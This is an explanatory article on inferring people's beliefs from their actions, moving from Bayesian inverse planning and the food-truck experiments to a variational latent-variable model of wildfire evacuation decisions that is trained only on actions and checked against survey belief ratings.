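# Inferring people's beliefs from their actions with a variational latent-variable model, and checking the result without belief labels

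## What it means to infer a belief from an action

Belief inference means trying to work out what someone took to be true from what they did. People do this constantly, as when a woman sees her husband pat his coat pockets at the front door and concludes that he thinks he has lost his keys. Psychologists study the skill as part of theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict behaviour through beliefs, desires and other unobservable states. Computer scientists have tried to build the same inference into statistical models. In the approach described here, the belief is an unknown quantity in a probability model that the modeller fits to records of what people saw and then did.

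### A resident who stays home

A woman lives on a wooded hillside. A neighbour phones to say that a wildfire is burning to the east and that officials have issued an evacuation warning. She thanks him and stays home.

An onlooker can't tell from the car in her driveway whether she thinks the danger is small. She may think it is grave but find it very hard to leave because she owns two horses and has no trailer.

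The neighbour's call is the *observation*: what a person saw or heard before acting. Staying home is the *action*. A *belief* is something she holds to be true of the world, firmly or only to a degree, for instance that her home is in danger. A *preference* is how much she wants one outcome over another, such as keeping the horses over keeping clear of the smoke. (Psychologists tend to say "desire" for this, economists "utility" and computer scientists "reward".)

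A bystander could record what a person observes and does, but not her belief or her preference. The modeller therefore has to represent these as *latent variables*, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes and that must be inferred from observed ones. A *belief variable* is a latent variable that represents whether, or how strongly, a person believes a stated proposition such as "my home is in danger".

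### Telling the story forwards, then backwards

The inference starts from an account of how a resident comes to act. She observes something about the world, the observation changes her beliefs, and her beliefs and preferences together lead to an action. Statisticians call this account a generative model because one could use it to generate imaginary residents. One would invent a fire, decide what each resident hears about it and then believes, and see who leaves. Each step is probabilistic, because some people dismiss a warning and some frightened people stay.

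The resident's beliefs matter because she sees so little of the fire. She cannot see over the ridge, she does not know what the wind will do at noon, and her neighbour may have the facts wrong. This condition, in which a person sees only part of the world and has to guess the rest, is called *partial observability*. If she could see everything, her beliefs would match the facts, and an observer would only need to infer her preferences. Because she can't, she may be wrong, and two households on the same street can believe different things because they heard different things.

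Bayes' rule runs the story backwards, from the action to the belief:

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{observation}, \text{action}) \;\propto\; P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief}) \times P(\text{belief} \mid \text{observation})$$

The last factor is how probable the belief was after she took the call, before anyone knew what she would do. The factor before it is how probable her action is for someone with that belief. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the product for every possible belief and then scales the results to add up to 1. This form of the rule assumes that the call affects what she does only through what she believes.

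As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people who get such a call come to believe that their home is in danger. Of those who believe it, 20% stay anyway; of those who do not, 90% stay. The probability that someone believes it and stays is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that someone does not believe it and stays is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Given that she stayed, the probability that she believes her home is in danger is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36), or 25%, down from 60% before her choice was known.

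Now suppose we take the horses into account, and 70% of owners with no trailer stay even when they believe the danger is real. If the other figures are unchanged, the first product becomes 0.42 and the estimate is about 54%. The call and the action are the same as before, but the onlooker has learned almost nothing about her belief. How much an action reveals about belief depends on what the modeller assumes about preference. This becomes a serious difficulty when a model has to learn beliefs and preferences from the same actions.

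### From mazes to food trucks

Cognitive scientists call this kind of reasoning Bayesian inverse planning. Planning goes from beliefs and desires to actions, and inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and desires from the actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum gave an early statement of this idea in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), where they treated understanding an action as inverting a model in which agents tend to pursue their goals rationally.

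Four years later, the same three researchers tested the idea on a larger scale in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Volunteers watched small circles move through simple mazes. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway and the volunteers rated how likely the circle was to be heading for each of three marked goals. If a circle went around a wall instead of through a gap that offered a shorter way to goal B, people rated B less likely, and the model's probability for B fell too. Across three experiments, the best version of the model correlated with people's average judgements at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line.

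Those figures make the theory look slightly better than it is. The best-performing version let the goal change midway in the first two experiments and allowed a stop along the way in the third. A crude rule that used only the circle's latest step also reached 0.96 in the first experiment, though it did much worse in the third. The model also didn't represent beliefs separately. It assumed that the circle could see the whole maze, so the circle's beliefs always matched what was there.

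Work on inferring mental states from actions began to include beliefs with the food-truck task, which first appeared in the conference paper *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account. In the task, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three trucks sometimes come to campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. From his door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns around and goes back to the Korean one.

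Sixteen observers watched short animations of this kind, which also showed how much of the campus the student could see at each step. They rated how much he liked each truck on seven-point scales. They also rated his belief, before he set off, about what was in the far spot: the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. For the path just described, they judged that he liked Mexican food best and had falsely believed that the Mexican truck, which never appears on the screen, was probably around the corner.

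The model reaches the same answer by making the alternatives less probable, without ruling them out completely. If the student had liked Korean food best, he probably wouldn't have walked past it. If he had liked Lebanese best, he would have stopped when he found it. That leaves Mexican as his most likely favorite, and he must have thought the Mexican truck was likely enough to be there to justify the detour.

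Formally, the model describes the student as solving a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of planning by someone who sees only part of the world. For a single step, Baker and colleagues write the inference as

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

This is the resident's rule in more detail. Reading from right to left, the model starts with a prior over the student's initial belief $B_0$, his desires $D$ and the situation $S$. It then gives the probability of what he sees, $P$, in that situation, which depends on his line of sight. Next, it updates his belief from $B_0$ to $B_1$ based on what he saw. The last term is the probability of his action $A$ given his new belief and his desires. On the left, $B$ stands for both beliefs together. Each step he takes carries a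 small penalty, and a meal brings a reward that depends on the truck. He usually takes the step with the best expected result but sometimes takes a worse one, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens to fit the observers' ratings.

### How well the model matched the observers

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones on 73 scenarios. They had built 78 but excluded five in which no combination of belief and desire made the student's path rational. The models' correlations with the observers' average ratings were as follows.

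| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second and third rows are good evidence that beliefs and costs both contribute to the match with the belief ratings, which almost disappears when either is removed.

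The rule in the last row has no mental states in it, only a few weights fitted to how the student moved, yet it matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule's predictions mostly fall into two clusters and miss the finer gradations, and that it does worst of all on desires. Those are fair points, but we still cannot conclude from the 0.78 alone that observers were reasoning about a mind.

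Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. This time 176 online participants saw only the student's path and the layout of the halls he searched. They knew how he ranked three food carts and had to infer from his movements where each one stood. His top two carts might also be closed, so he could turn away from a cart he liked. The full model's inferences correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91 and the movement rule's at 0.61, even though the researchers had refitted the rule for the new task.

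In the first experiment, the model matched observers' ratings of beliefs less closely than their ratings of desires, partly because the belief ratings varied more. Small changes in the position of a wall or a starting point changed what observers thought the student had believed, but barely affected what they thought he liked. More generally, Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that actions often show directly what a person wants. Reaching for a glass shows that a person wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass. Their 2011 correlations were 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, but the participants and scenarios appear to be the same as those in the 2017 paper, so the two papers should count as one experiment.

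### Whose beliefs?

The student in these experiments is a shape that the experimenters moved along a path they had designed, and it had no beliefs about the trucks. The correlations measure how closely the model's belief attributions match those of people watching the shape. The experiments could not test whether those attributions are correct.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even in settings where others do not. A model of rational agents would then describe the observers well and the actors badly. For example, twenty neighbours might look at the hillside house and agree that its owner cannot be worried. A model that agreed with all twenty would score very well against their judgments, even if the owner was in the stable, terrified.

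The trucks were also easier to model because the researchers could list every possible arrangement and set the cost of every step themselves. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe this as a limitation of standard tests of inverse planning, since in everyday life nobody supplies the options or their costs. A modeller studying a wildfire has to learn much of this from data.

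It is hard to train a model to infer beliefs using *labels*, the right answers recorded alongside each example, because only the believer can supply them. Nobody is going to stop a woman who is loading her car to ask how strongly, from 1 to 5, she believes that she might die. Researchers can ask her months later, but by then she knows whether the house burned, and that may affect what she remembers believing. Her action is easier to establish, because she either left or stayed and will probably remember which.

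Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (a different Chen), therefore built a model that learns without belief labels. Their data come from surveys of people who lived through major wildfires, including the Kincade fire in California in 2019 and the Marshall fire in Colorado in 2021. The surveys record whether residents learned of the danger from officials, from someone they knew, or from flames or embers nearby. They also record how residents first reacted (carrying on as before, looking for more information, preparing and then waiting, or acting at once) and whether they eventually evacuated. The model has a variable for each of six beliefs: that the fire would damage or destroy the resident's home, that it would damage or destroy the neighbourhood, that the resident might be injured, that the resident might die, that other people,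 pets or livestock might be injured, and that these others might die. The model learned from observations and actions alone, by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Residents had also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they had held each belief, and the researchers used these ratings only after training, to check whether residents to whom the model gave a higher probability of holding a belief had also rated it higher. They measured this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no tendency to rise or fall together) to 1 (the same order).

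## Choosing the belief variables and writing down the model

The six beliefs in the wildfire model are a small selection of what a resident might believe as a fire approaches. The woman on the hillside may also believe that the road out is clear, that officials tend to exaggerate, or that the wind will turn by evening. A modeller cannot include every belief, so they have to choose which ones to represent. They also have to decide whether people hold beliefs outright or by degrees, how one belief affects another, how long beliefs last and how they lead to actions. The modeller makes these decisions before training, and they limit what the model can infer.

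### Which propositions to include

Chen, Cova and colleagues, who built the wildfire model, took their six propositions from the post-fire surveys. Those surveys were based on the Protective Action Decision Model, a theory of how people respond to hazards and disasters. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) sets out the theory's revised form.

The theory starts with the information that reaches people: the sight or smell of a hazard, the behaviour of others, and warnings. People who pay attention to this information and understand it then form perceptions of the threat, of the protective actions open to them, and of the stakeholders involved, for instance whether they can trust the officials who issued the warning. They decide what to do based on these perceptions, and their circumstances help or hinder them. Some people want to leave but have no car, no safe route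 or nowhere to go. People who are unsure at any stage tend to look for more information, which can start the process again.

All six beliefs in the wildfire model are perceptions of the threat. Lindell and Perry list four personal impacts that people may expect from a disaster: death, injury, property damage and disruption to daily life. The six beliefs cover the first three but not disruption. They also don't cover whether leaving would protect people or whether officials are knowledgeable.

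This could be a serious gap. Lindell and Perry report that perceived risk is usually an important influence on whether people protect themselves, but that other perceptions also matter, sometimes more. In the studies they review, though, the perceived cost, time and effort of a precaution had only small and statistically non-significant correlations with whether people took it. Lindell and Perry say this may be because most of those precautions needed few resources. Moving two horses without a trailer takes a great deal of effort, so the weak correlations may not apply to it.

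Suppose the woman on the hillside is sure that her house will burn but stays because she believes that fire has cut the only road. A model with no variable for the road will tend to infer from her staying that she is not very worried. If the modeller adds the belief "I can get out safely", the model can also explain her staying by her doubt that she can. The estimate of how worried she is then becomes less certain, as it should, because her staying fits both explanations.

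The surveys touched on this by asking residents whether they had believed that staying at home was safer than moving to a nearby building or shelter. Chen and colleagues grouped that question with residents' beliefs from before or at the time of the fire and did not make it one of the six latent variables. Keeping to the six had a practical advantage, because residents had rated those propositions after each kind of warning.

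The background questions also complicate the claim that the model learns without belief labels. Residents reported how likely they had thought it, before the fire, that a wildfire would threaten their property. These answers are self-reported beliefs, and they appear to give the model its starting point. But they don't cover the six propositions during the fire, so the model still has to infer how residents' beliefs changed as the fire approached.

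### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

Each of the six belief variables is binary, so at any moment a resident either holds the belief or does not. The model outputs a probability, say 0.7, that she holds it.

Because the variable is binary, a probability of 0.7 strictly means that an onlooker would be 70% sure the woman is convinced her home will burn. It is easy to misread it as her own estimate of the chance of fire. The survey, however, asked residents how strongly they had believed each statement, from 1 to 5. Comparing the model's probabilities with these answers therefore assumes that residents who are more likely to hold a belief also tend to hold it more strongly. This seems reasonable on average, but it will fail for someone who is quite certain but whose actions reveal little about her belief, since the model may give her a probability of 0.5.

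A modeller could give each belief five levels to match the survey. Six beliefs would then have 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, compared with 2⁶ = 64 for yes-or-no beliefs. The modeller could also describe a belief as a set of probabilities over states of the world, as Baker and colleagues did for the student looking for lunch. That works well for a parking spot, which holds one truck, the other truck or nothing. It is more awkward here because a resident can believe all six propositions at once, so the modeller would have to rewrite them as complete descriptions of how the fire might turn out.

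### The two parts of the model

The wildfire model follows each resident through three steps: a warning from officials, a warning from someone the resident knows, and flames or embers nearby. For each step there is an observation $o_t$, a set of six yes-or-no beliefs $\mathbf{b}_t$ and an action $a_t$. Chen and colleagues write the probability of the beliefs and the action as

$$p(a_t, \mathbf{b}_t \mid \mathbf{b}_{t-1}, o_t) = p(a_t \mid \mathbf{b}_t)\; p(\mathbf{b}_t \mid \mathbf{b}_{t-1}, o_t)$$

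The last factor, the *belief transition prior*, predicts the resident's current beliefs from her earlier beliefs and the new observation, without using her action. The factor before it, the *action model*, gives the probability of each action for someone with those beliefs. Together they describe how the hillside resident forms beliefs and acts on them over time.

The earlier beliefs $\mathbf{b}_{t-1}$ let alarm build up. Someone frightened by the neighbour's call is already alarmed when she sees embers. Without $\mathbf{b}_{t-1}$, the model would treat each piece of news as her first. Including $\mathbf{b}_{t-1}$ only helps if the steps follow the order in which each person experienced the events, and some people see the flames before anyone warns them.

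The equation assumes, as in the hillside example, that news affects what a person does only through her beliefs. This assumption is stronger here because the model includes only six beliefs. Lindell and Perry describe a case that violates it, in which a source with enough credibility or power may get people to leave immediately without explaining why they should. If a sheriff's deputy bangs on the door and the woman leaves because he told her to, a model with only threat beliefs has to infer that she was probably frightened.

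### From a phone call to six probabilities

The model has to turn an observation such as "a neighbour rang about a fire to the east" into a probability that the resident believes her home is in danger. Chen and colleagues use a language model for this, a version of Qwen with about 8 billion parameters. They address it as though it were the resident, give it her history, what she has observed, her previous beliefs and one candidate belief, and ask whether she is likely to hold that belief.

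The researchers use the language model's *embedding* of the text, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, as evidence rather than simply accepting the answer. They keep the language model frozen and train only the parts they built on top of it on what residents did.

The model uses this evidence to give each belief a score, called a single-belief potential. A positive score favours holding the belief and a negative score counts against it. The score starts from whether the embedding is closer to an embedding for "yes" or one for "no", which helps prevent the model from learning a variable with its meaning reversed.

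Chen and colleagues also prompt the language model for an interaction score for each pair of beliefs. The score is below 1 if the two beliefs weaken each other and above 1 if they strengthen each other. Some connections are almost logical, since a fire that destroys someone's home has also damaged the neighbourhood. Others are psychological, as when fear for the house makes someone think about her own safety. Six beliefs make 15 pairs, and training can adjust how the beliefs in each pair interact.

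In simplified notation, the probability of a particular combination of beliefs is

$$p(\mathbf{b}_t \mid \mathbf{b}_{t-1}, o_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\, b_i + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}\, b_i b_j\Big)$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the resident holds belief $i$ and 0 if she does not, $\phi_i$ is the single-belief score, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the interaction score, which counts only when she holds both $i$ and $j$. The scores depend on what she has just observed and what she believed before. The weight of a combination of beliefs is the exponential of the sum of its scores. Dividing by $Z$, the total of the weights for all combinations, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

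Suppose there are two beliefs, "my home will burn" with a score of 1 and "I might be injured" with a score of −0.5. If they do not interact, the weights are 1 for holding neither, $e^{1} = 2.718$ for the home belief alone, $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ for the injury belief alone and $e^{0.5} = 1.649$ for both. The total is 5.974. If holding both adds a bonus of 1 to the score, the weight for both rises to $e^{1.5} = 4.482$ and the total to 8.807.

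| Beliefs held | Probability without interaction | Probability with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.167 | 0.114 |
| Home only | 0.455 | 0.309 |
| Injury only | 0.102 | 0.069 |
| Both | 0.276 | 0.509 |

The *marginal* for a belief is the probability that she holds it, whatever else she believes. Without interaction, the marginal for the home belief is 0.455 + 0.276 = 0.731, and the marginal for the injury belief is 0.378. With the bonus, these marginals become 0.818 and 0.578. The injury belief goes from unlikely to likely without new evidence about injury. That is the purpose of an interaction, but it also means a mistaken interaction score can spread an error from one belief to another.

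The change also affects the model's prediction of what she will do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of people with neither belief leave, 30% with only one leave, and 90% with both leave. Averaged over the four rows, her chance of leaving is 43% without the interaction and 58% with it.

The wildfire model does the same calculation with six beliefs. For each belief, it adds the weights of the 32 combinations in which the resident holds that belief, then divides the sum by the total weight of all 64 combinations.

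### From beliefs to actions

The action model scores every available action and converts the scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues compute the scores with an attention mechanism, which produces a six-by-six table of weights for each action. Each entry describes how one belief changes what another contributes to that action. If each belief instead had a fixed weight for each action, fear for the animals would count the same whether or not the resident was also afraid for herself.

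For preparing, acting at once and evacuating, the weights were concentrated on damage to the home and the resident's own injury or death. For carrying on as before and staying, they shifted towards harm to other people, pets and livestock. Chen and colleagues think this means that people who see little danger to themselves respond more to social concerns and responsibilities.

The woman on the hillside may instead be very frightened for herself but stay because of her horses. The model has no variable for how much she wants to save them, so her attachment could appear as a heavy weight on the belief that animals might die. The attention weights describe how the model calculates an action, so they don't show which explanation of her behaviour is right.

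Preferences may also enter through the prompt about actions, which tells the language model to consider the resident's background. The survey questions that the researchers selected include age, employment, children in the household and past evacuations. Two residents with the same six beliefs can therefore get different action probabilities, although the formula $p(a_t \mid \mathbf{b}_t)$ does not include their circumstances. This probably improves the predictions, but it also makes it harder to say that beliefs alone explain them.

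### Learning the link, or working it out from goals

The wildfire model learns from data how people with given beliefs tend to act. Baker and colleagues didn't need to learn this for the food trucks, because they set the rewards and costs themselves and could calculate what a student with given beliefs should do.

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier example of the learned approach. In its model, a person's belief is a set of probabilities over possible states of the world. An input-output hidden Markov model updates those probabilities as new information comes in. It describes how an unseen state changes in response to actions and how that state produces observations. Each action has a typical belief, which the researchers estimate from recorded decisions. The person is most likely to choose the action whose typical belief is closest to her current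 one.

Suppose the only belief in a wildfire model is the probability that the fire will reach the house. The typical probability is 0.1 for people who carry on as before, 0.4 for people who look for more information and 0.9 for people who leave. The boundaries are halfway between these values, at 0.25 and 0.65, so someone who thinks the chance is 0.5 will most likely look for more information. An advantage of this model is that the thresholds are easy to read from it, but it doesn't explain why the threshold for leaving is 0.65. The reason might be concern about horses or traffic, or a bad experience in a shelter.

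Models that include goals can offer that kind of explanation. A recent example comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, a system that answers questions about people's mental states in many different settings. When it infers a belief from a person's situation and action, its calculation amounts to

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{situation}, \text{action}) \;\propto\; P(\text{belief} \mid \text{situation}) \sum_{\text{goal}} P(\text{goal})\, P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief}, \text{goal})$$

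The important difference from the wildfire model is that the action depends on the person's goal as well as her belief. The sum runs over every goal she might have, and the factor in front of it is an average over her earlier beliefs and what she may have observed. AutoToM assumes that she acts rationally given what she believes and wants.

AutoToM uses a language model to suggest a few possible values for each unknown, discard the unlikely ones and estimate each probability in the formula, without working out a plan for the resident. It therefore does not need training on records of residents' past actions, but it depends on the language model's estimates of what a rational person would do.

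Zhang and colleagues also automate the choice of variables. AutoToM starts with a small model and tries adding others, such as a goal. It scores each version by

$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer (a measure of its uncertainty), $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is a small penalty for each one. AutoToM adds a variable only if the score rises. This keeps models small and answers definite, but being definite is not the same as being right. In the invented example of the hillside resident, taking the horses into account moved the estimate from 25% to 54%. That raises the entropy from 0.81 to almost 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If adding a preference variable had that effect, the rule would reject it, even though it revealed a real doubt about her belief. AutoToM could avoid this mistake if the language model included her preference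 from the start.

A model of rational action and a learned action model are useful for different things. If the county starts lending out horse trailers, a model that includes residents' goals and how hard it is to move their animals can predict that more horse owners will leave. A learned action model would need data from a fire in which trailers were available, or would have to rely on its language model's prediction of the effect. But if frightened people sometimes freeze, a learned model can estimate from data how often this happens, while a model of rational action has to explain it by an unusual goal or a lack of fear. Baker and colleagues could drop the few scenarios in which their model could not explain the actions as rational, but a researcher studying real evacuations can hardly exclude the residents who behaved strangely.

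Simulators use planning in the forward direction. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator based partly on the Protective Action Decision Model. Each simulated person has separate scores from 0 to 1 for risk perception, trust in alerts and sensitivity to threats. A language model chooses a goal, such as staying put or collecting dependents, and then a route, and a path-finding program works out the next few steps. For example, an agent at work who has little trust in the authorities may ignore a text message about a fire if the message adds that there is no need to evacuate yet.

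This simulator includes trust, which is missing from the six beliefs, and can represent someone who drives towards a fire to fetch a pet. But the researchers choose the traits rather than infer them from behaviour. The results are also hard to check against reality because, as Mendoza and colleagues point out, existing data record overall traffic flows or answers to later surveys, not the series of decisions each person made.

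### How much the choices mattered

Chen and colleagues tested several of their choices, starting with the number of beliefs, by changing the wildfire model and retraining it. The table gives the share of actions each version predicted correctly. The intermediate actions are residents' immediate reactions to each piece of news.

| Beliefs in the model | Intermediate actions | Final decision to leave or stay |
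|---|---|---|
| Own injury, own death | 0.618 | 0.904 |
| The same two, plus home and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 0.914 |
| All six | 0.844 | 0.916 |

They conclude that two beliefs are too few to capture what drives the decisions, although two did nearly as well as six for the final decision. They may be right, but the two-belief version also contained nothing about property, and a person can hose down the roof without expecting to be hurt. A model with one belief about the home and one about injury would show whether the result depends on the number of beliefs or on their subject.

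The model's estimates for "I might die" correlated more strongly with the survey when the model had only two beliefs (0.33) than when it had all six (0.18). Chen and colleagues suggest that when there are fewer variables, each must explain more of people's actions, which brings it closer to what people really believed. This explanation does not fit the other belief, "I might become injured", for which the correlation was 0.26 with two beliefs and 0.30 with six.

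Adding beliefs takes little extra computing time at this scale. Going through every combination took 3.0 milliseconds with six beliefs and 3.7 with fifteen, although the number of combinations rose from 64 to 32,768, because a graphics processor can evaluate them in parallel. The researchers also tried two approximations. Mean-field inference, which treats the beliefs as independent and adjusts each to the average state of the others, took 1.6 milliseconds with six beliefs and 2.8 with fifteen. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples combinations one after another, took 19 and 44 milliseconds. With six beliefs, both approximations lowered accuracy on intermediate actions by about two percentage points but did not lower it on the final decision. For ten and fifteen beliefs the researchers report only the times, so we know that a larger model runs quickly but not whether it would infer the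 extra beliefs well. Exact calculation would become impractical at some point, since thirty beliefs would have over a billion combinations.

Next, they removed the interactions between beliefs. They ranked the 15 pairs of beliefs by how strongly the two beliefs rose and fell together across residents, once in the model and once in the survey, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.66 for the full model, and removing the interactions lowered it. In versions trained without the ELBO, agreement was 0.55 with the interactions and 0.49 without them.

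The survey's pattern is only weak evidence that one belief influences another within a person. Two beliefs can rise together across residents without affecting each other, because people who see flames become more worried about both their homes and their lives.

Removing the dependence on earlier beliefs made the inferred beliefs follow the survey ratings less closely over time. It also weakened the tendency for inferred beliefs to change most when residents changed what they were doing. Neither removal much affected how well the model estimated each belief separately, so a researcher who only wants to know who thought their home was in danger could probably use a simpler model.

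The wording of the prompts mattered. Chen and colleagues compared their usual prompt, which tells the language model "you are a resident", with a third-person version. They also tried three variations on the first-person prompt, which used probabilistic wording, a few worked examples, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Prompt | Agreement on belief pairs | Correlation for own injury | Intermediate actions | Final decision |
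|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.844 | 0.916 |
| Third person | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| Probabilistic wording | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.857 |
| Worked examples | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.806 | 0.874 |

They attribute the gap between first and third person to optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. A language model may reproduce this bias when it answers as the resident but not when it describes her from outside. The results for separate beliefs give this explanation some support, because the correlation for the belief about the resident's own injury fell further than any other.

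In Chen and colleagues' results, step-by-step reasoning in the first person lowered the agreement on pairs as much as the third person did. This does not support their further claim that the format of the prompt matters little compared with its point of view. All of these agreement scores also rest on only 15 pairs. By a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent, the gap between 0.66 and 0.41 is less than one standard error, so chance could easily account for it.

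The first-person and third-person versions predicted intermediate actions equally well (both at 0.844), so those predictions alone gave no reason to prefer one version's beliefs to the other's.

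## Training the model on actions alone

In the wildfire model, the belief transition prior predicts beliefs from news, and the action model predicts actions from beliefs. Chen and colleagues could have trained these two parts separately if they had used residents' belief ratings in training, but they kept the ratings for testing. They therefore had to train both parts together using *action supervision*, in which recorded actions are the only targets.

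For one resident at one step, the model's probability for her action is a sum over everything she might believe:

$$p(a_t \mid \mathbf{b}_{t-1}, o_t) = \sum_{\mathbf{b}_t} p(a_t \mid \mathbf{b}_t)\, p(\mathbf{b}_t \mid \mathbf{b}_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Training should make this probability high for the actions that residents really took. Chen and colleagues maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never larger than the logarithm of this probability, rather than the logarithm itself. The ELBO requires a third component, the *inference network*, which estimates a resident's beliefs from both her observation and her action.

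### Deriving the bound

Here $p(a)$ is short for the probability above, $p(\mathbf{b})$ for the belief transition prior, and $q(\mathbf{b})$ for the inference network's estimate, all for the same resident and step.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ln p(a) &= \ln \sum_{\mathbf{b}} p(a \mid \mathbf{b})\, p(\mathbf{b}) \\
&= \ln \sum_{\mathbf{b}} q(\mathbf{b})\, \frac{p(a \mid \mathbf{b})\, p(\mathbf{b})}{q(\mathbf{b})} \\
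&\ge \sum_{\mathbf{b}} q(\mathbf{b}) \ln \frac{p(a \mid \mathbf{b})\, p(\mathbf{b})}{q(\mathbf{b})} \\
&= \sum_{\mathbf{b}} q(\mathbf{b}) \ln p(a \mid \mathbf{b}) \;-\; \sum_{\mathbf{b}} q(\mathbf{b}) \ln \frac{q(\mathbf{b})}{p(\mathbf{b})}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line multiplies and divides by $q(\mathbf{b})$, which turns the sum into an average weighted by the network's guess. The third line moves the logarithm inside the average. Because a logarithm rises more and more slowly, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). For example, the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.92, while the average of their logarithms is 0.69. The last line splits the logarithm into two sums.

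The ELBO is the sum on the left, the *action term*, minus the sum on the right, the *KL term*. The action term is high when the beliefs the network guesses make the recorded action likely. The KL term is the KL divergence from the guess to the prior, which is what the model predicts without using the action. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the guess moves away from the prior.

Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, derive a bound of this kind from an exact equation, which in the present notation is

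$$\ln p(a) = \text{ELBO} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{b}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{b} \mid a)\big)$$

Here $p(\mathbf{b} \mid a)$ is the *exact posterior*, the distribution over her beliefs that Bayes' rule gives once her action is known. The ELBO is below the true logarithm by exactly as much as the network's estimate differs from this posterior.

### One belief, worked through

Suppose that the only belief is "my home is in danger" and that the prior gives a resident a 0.3 probability of holding it after a phone call. She leaves. The action model gives leaving a probability of 0.8 if she holds the belief and 0.2 if she does not. (All these figures are invented.)

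The probability that she leaves is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and ln 0.38 is −0.968. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she holds the belief given that she left is 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632. The table shows the bound for this guess and two others in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

| Inference network's guess | Action term | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 (same as the prior) | −1.194 | 0 | −1.194 |
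| 0.632 (exact posterior) | −0.734 | 0.234 | −0.968 |
| 0.900 | −0.362 | 0.794 | −1.156 |

With the exact posterior, the bound equals ln 0.38, or about −0.968. If the network returns the prior, the KL term is zero, but the bound falls to −1.194 because the prior doesn't take her departure into account and so explains it badly. A guess of 0.9 explains her departure very well, but it is so far from the prior that the KL term is large and the bound is again too low.

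### How an action changes the prior

The belief transition prior does not take the action as input, but training still adjusts it in response to actions. The action is an input to the inference network and changes its estimate of the person's belief. The KL term penalises any difference between this estimate and the prior, so training moves each towards the other.

With the figures above, among people who get the same phone call, the exact posterior is 0.632 for those who leave and 0.097 for those who stay. If 38% leave, as the model predicts, the posteriors average 0.3, which equals the prior, so the prior doesn't change. If half leave, the posteriors average 0.364, and setting the prior to this value minimises the average KL term. The model then predicts that more people will leave after such a call. If the action model stayed fixed, repeating this update would bring the prior to 0.5, where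 the model predicts that half leave. In practice, training also changes the action model, so it can also correct the prediction by raising the probability of leaving for people who hold the belief.

Chen and colleagues also use a language model in this path, prompting it with the resident's observation and action and asking whether she likely holds a given belief. A small trained layer turns the embedding into a probability. Residents don't supply labels, but what the language model has learned about what evacuees tend to believe can influence the prior through the KL term. In effect, the prior learns to predict from the news alone what the inference network will output when it also has the action.

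### The beliefs that the model reports

When the wildfire model makes predictions for residents outside its training data, Chen and colleagues drop the inference network and use only the belief transition prior and the action model. Testing predictions of actions requires this, because the inference network's input includes the action to be predicted.

As a result, the model predicts a resident's beliefs from their circumstances. In the example, it would give 0.3 both for a woman who got the call and left and for a neighbour with the same background who got the same call and stayed. Bayes' rule would give 0.632 for the woman and 0.097 for the neighbour. After each step, Chen and colleagues also have the language model describe the consequences of an action and use the description as the next observation, which gives actions some influence on later beliefs. But they say this action is sampled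 from the model, so it may not be the one the resident took.

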